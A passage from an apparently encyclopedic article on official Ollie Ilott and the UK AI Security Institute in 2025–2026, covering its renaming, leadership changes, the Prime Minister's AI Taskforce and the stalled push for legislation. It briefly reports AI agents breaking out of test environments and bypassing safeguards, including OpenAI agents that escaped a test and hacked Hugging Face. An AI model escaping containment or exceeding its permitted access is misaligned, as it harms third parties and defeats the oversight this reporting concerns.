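Meyer and Rachovitsa linked the new name to the Trump administration's priorities. Days before the change, the UK and the US had refused to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit. The UK cited concerns about global governance and national security. The timing makes American influence plausible but does not prove it.

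The institute's later work suggests that the critics were right about bias but overestimated how much else had changed. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on loss of control over AI, but Kyle's letter allowed for that work and the institute continued it. Rachovitsa noted that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials, and argued that it now dealt only with security. But the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "human influence" among the areas the institute tested, and in 2026 the institute was still advertising for an engineer to study AI's effects on society.

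### The institute in August 2025

In May 2025 the institute published a research agenda that it said would tackle the hardest technical challenges in AI security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). By August, when Ilott moved to his new post at DSIT, the institute was regularly testing leading models and had working relationships with their developers and with other governments. It still had no legal right to test models, although Ilott and Leung had called legislation a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

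Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser that August while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. Transformer called it a "transitional time" for the institute when Adam Beaumont, previously AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director.

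## Director general for AI from August 2025

In August 2025 Ilott stopped running the institute and became interim director general for AI. In that role he oversaw both the institute and "AI opportunities", according to DSIT's biography. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, had written a plan for those opportunities after Labour won the 2024 election. In the government's official response to Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers agreed to expand the computing capacity under British control at least twentyfold. The programme also included AI skills training and AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for new data centres.

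Ilott could still influence the institute's direction, but Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, now ran it as interim director. The institute confirmed the appointment only after Transformer asked about it. Beaumont, who had worked in government since 2007, said he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security". Transformer expected him to strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. For most of the next year, both the institute's director and the official above him were interim.

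### A wider post, and whether Ilott won it

In February 2026 DSIT advertised a permanent and much larger version of Ilott's job, director general for emerging technology and AI. Dunton reported a salary of up to £174,000. According to DSIT's candidate pack, *Director General for Emerging Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, an external candidate could expect that amount, while an existing civil servant's pay would follow the usual rules.

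The new director general would lead strategy, investment and regulation for AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, engineering biology and advanced materials. They would also be responsible for online safety, including harmful deepfakes, and have 500 staff. On AI, they would carry out the action plan, oversee the institute and develop regulation. DSIT did not require a technical specialist. Emran Mian, by then the permanent secretary, wanted someone with "deep technical curiosity" who could "empower experts", similar to what Hogarth had wanted from Ilott in 2023.

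Applications closed on 22 March. Shortlisted candidates were to meet Clifford, among others, before panel interviews in the week of 11 May.

Ilott's biographies from that spring are inconsistent about his title. WIG's *Breakfast Briefing with Ollie Ilott*, for an event on 29 April, has "Director General, Emerging Technology and AI" in the heading but "Interim Director General for Artificial Intelligence" in the text. He can't have won the competition by then, because the interviews were still two weeks away. London Tech Week's *Ollie Ilot*, for a session on 8 June, has "Interim" in the heading but the full title in the text. It also lists online harms, quantum and robotics among his responsibilities, so he was probably doing the wider job by then.

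No source reports that Ilott, or anyone else, won the permanent post. The most likely explanation is that he covered the wider job as an interim and event organisers sometimes left "interim" out of his title. He may have won the permanent post in May or June, but DSIT's abolition was announced in July.

The two events are also the clearest evidence of Ilott speaking in public as director general. At the April briefing he was due to discuss progress on the action plan, cooperation between government and business, and how research on advanced AI informs policy and public safety. The June session was called "The Next Wave of AI: Building, Scaling and Winning from the UK". The organisers published these topics but not his remarks, so "Our First Year" remains the best guide to his views, though it predates his responsibility for AI adoption.

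### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

The government announced DSIT's abolition after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), ministers divided DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department. The new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC) combined No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

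The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce belongs to the OPMC. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives it the job of directing and carrying out the government's AI strategy and leading AI adoption across the public sector. Like the 2023 taskforce, it is modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Its main aims are economic growth and better public services, whereas the 2023 taskforce concentrated on the risks of frontier models.

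Three people can claim to lead the AI Taskforce. Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and "will lead the Taskforce", according to the Cabinet Office. On 10 August, Civil Service World reported that Ilott would lead it as a director general. The taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the most senior civil servant (Markson, 2026, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*).

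These roles fit together if Narayan is politically responsible, Vallance guides the work and has direct access to the Prime Minister, and Ilott runs the team of officials. That would be a normal arrangement in Whitehall and similar to Ilott's work with Hogarth in 2023, but no published job description confirms it. Civil Service World is the only source for Ilott's appointment.

It is also unclear whether Ilott still oversees the institute. Responsibility for the institute moved to the OPMC as well, but the Cabinet Office did not say that the institute would become part of the taskforce. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed three government witnesses for the MPs' 13 October evidence session on AI safety: the institute's director; Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary; and Alexandra Jones, a director general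 from the business department. Ilott's absence from the list is weak evidence that he no longer oversees the institute, since committees and departments choose witnesses for many reasons.

### New leaders at the institute

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, Rishi Sunak's former AI adviser and founder of the start-up Look After My Bills, became the institute's director. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. Burnikell was already at the institute, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* presents both men as joining it. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director. He had therefore worked under Ilott.

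The Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, who gave up her full-time posts at the end of September, had become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. These roles give the taskforce a direct link to the institute, regardless of Ilott's formal responsibilities.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, committee chair Liam Byrne (2026) complained to the new director, de Zoete, that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. De Zoete appeared at the committee's October hearing.

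### One official for adoption and testing

From August 2025 until at least the following summer, Ilott was responsible both for spreading AI through the economy and for the body that tests AI for dangers. DSIT argued in its candidate pack that a single senior leader could make policy, investment and regulation "coherent and mutually reinforcing" and "balance innovation and risk", so that the country stayed competitive without losing public trust or endangering national security.

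Arguments from MPs suggest that the two aims support each other. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that trust had already suffered because AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Narayan similarly told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the country needs to understand AI and have confidence in it to benefit from it. If they are right, an official in charge of adoption has good reason to want rigorous testing, though neither argued that the same official should be in charge of both.

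The argument against is about independence. Discussing the institute in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf warned that evaluators need insulation from industry partnerships. Her point applies more strongly to the director general, whom DSIT expected to "secure strategic partnerships" with leading firms while overseeing the people who test AI companies' models. DSIT did not explain in the pack what the director general should do if a bad test result threatened one of those partnerships.

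ControlAI, a campaign group, objected to the institute's lack of authority and proposed turning it into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The regulator would still have been under DSIT, the department responsible for AI growth.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argued on practical grounds that the institute should not lead the use of AI in public services, because this would overstretch its technical staff. Their argument supports keeping the institute's own job narrow, but it does not rule out a single official above the institute who also oversees a separate adoption team.

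Like Ilott, Jade Leung had both responsibilities. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, she was to help the country "unlock the benefits" of AI while continuing as the institute's chief technology officer. Narayan later praised her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones. Her career shows that one person can do both jobs, but the institute publishes too little about its tests for outsiders to tell whether combining them affected its judgement.

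### The promised basis in law

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a basis in law, which they thought would make it more independent. According to ControlAI, the government repeated this promise in its January 2025 response to Clifford's plan.

The promise could mean that Parliament would establish the institute as a body in its own right, with a purpose set out in an Act, which would make it harder for ministers to close it or change its mission. It could also mean that Parliament would give the institute powers, such as a right to test models before release, which would reduce its dependence on companies.

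By December 2026 it had neither. That October, the AI Security Institute still described itself as a directorate of DSIT, although it was by then part of a different department, the OPMC. Because the institute had no separate legal existence, the government could move it there along with other parts of DSIT's work.

Pressure for legislation grew in the summer of 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Narayan told Parliament that the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had been doubling in length every five months since late 2024. The previous December, the institute had estimated that the doubling took about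 eight months. But in a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

That month, the institute lost its voluntary access to new models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, wrote that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The episode is good evidence that the institute cannot rely on companies' goodwill, but a British law might not have prevented it. As the business committee noted, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British courts and regulators.

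In October, Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) that the government planned to change legislation and introduce a new system for responding to incidents. After the hearing on 13 October, however, Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

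His committee published its own answer on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require companies to report incidents, or stop a dangerous release. It praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, so nothing obliges a company to act if the two disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about acceptable risk, which is consistent with Ilott and Leung's view that the institute should inform decisions and not certify models.

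On 29 November the institute's leaders, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister to warn that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs and set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

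Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation before the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not announce a bill to give the institute a legal basis.
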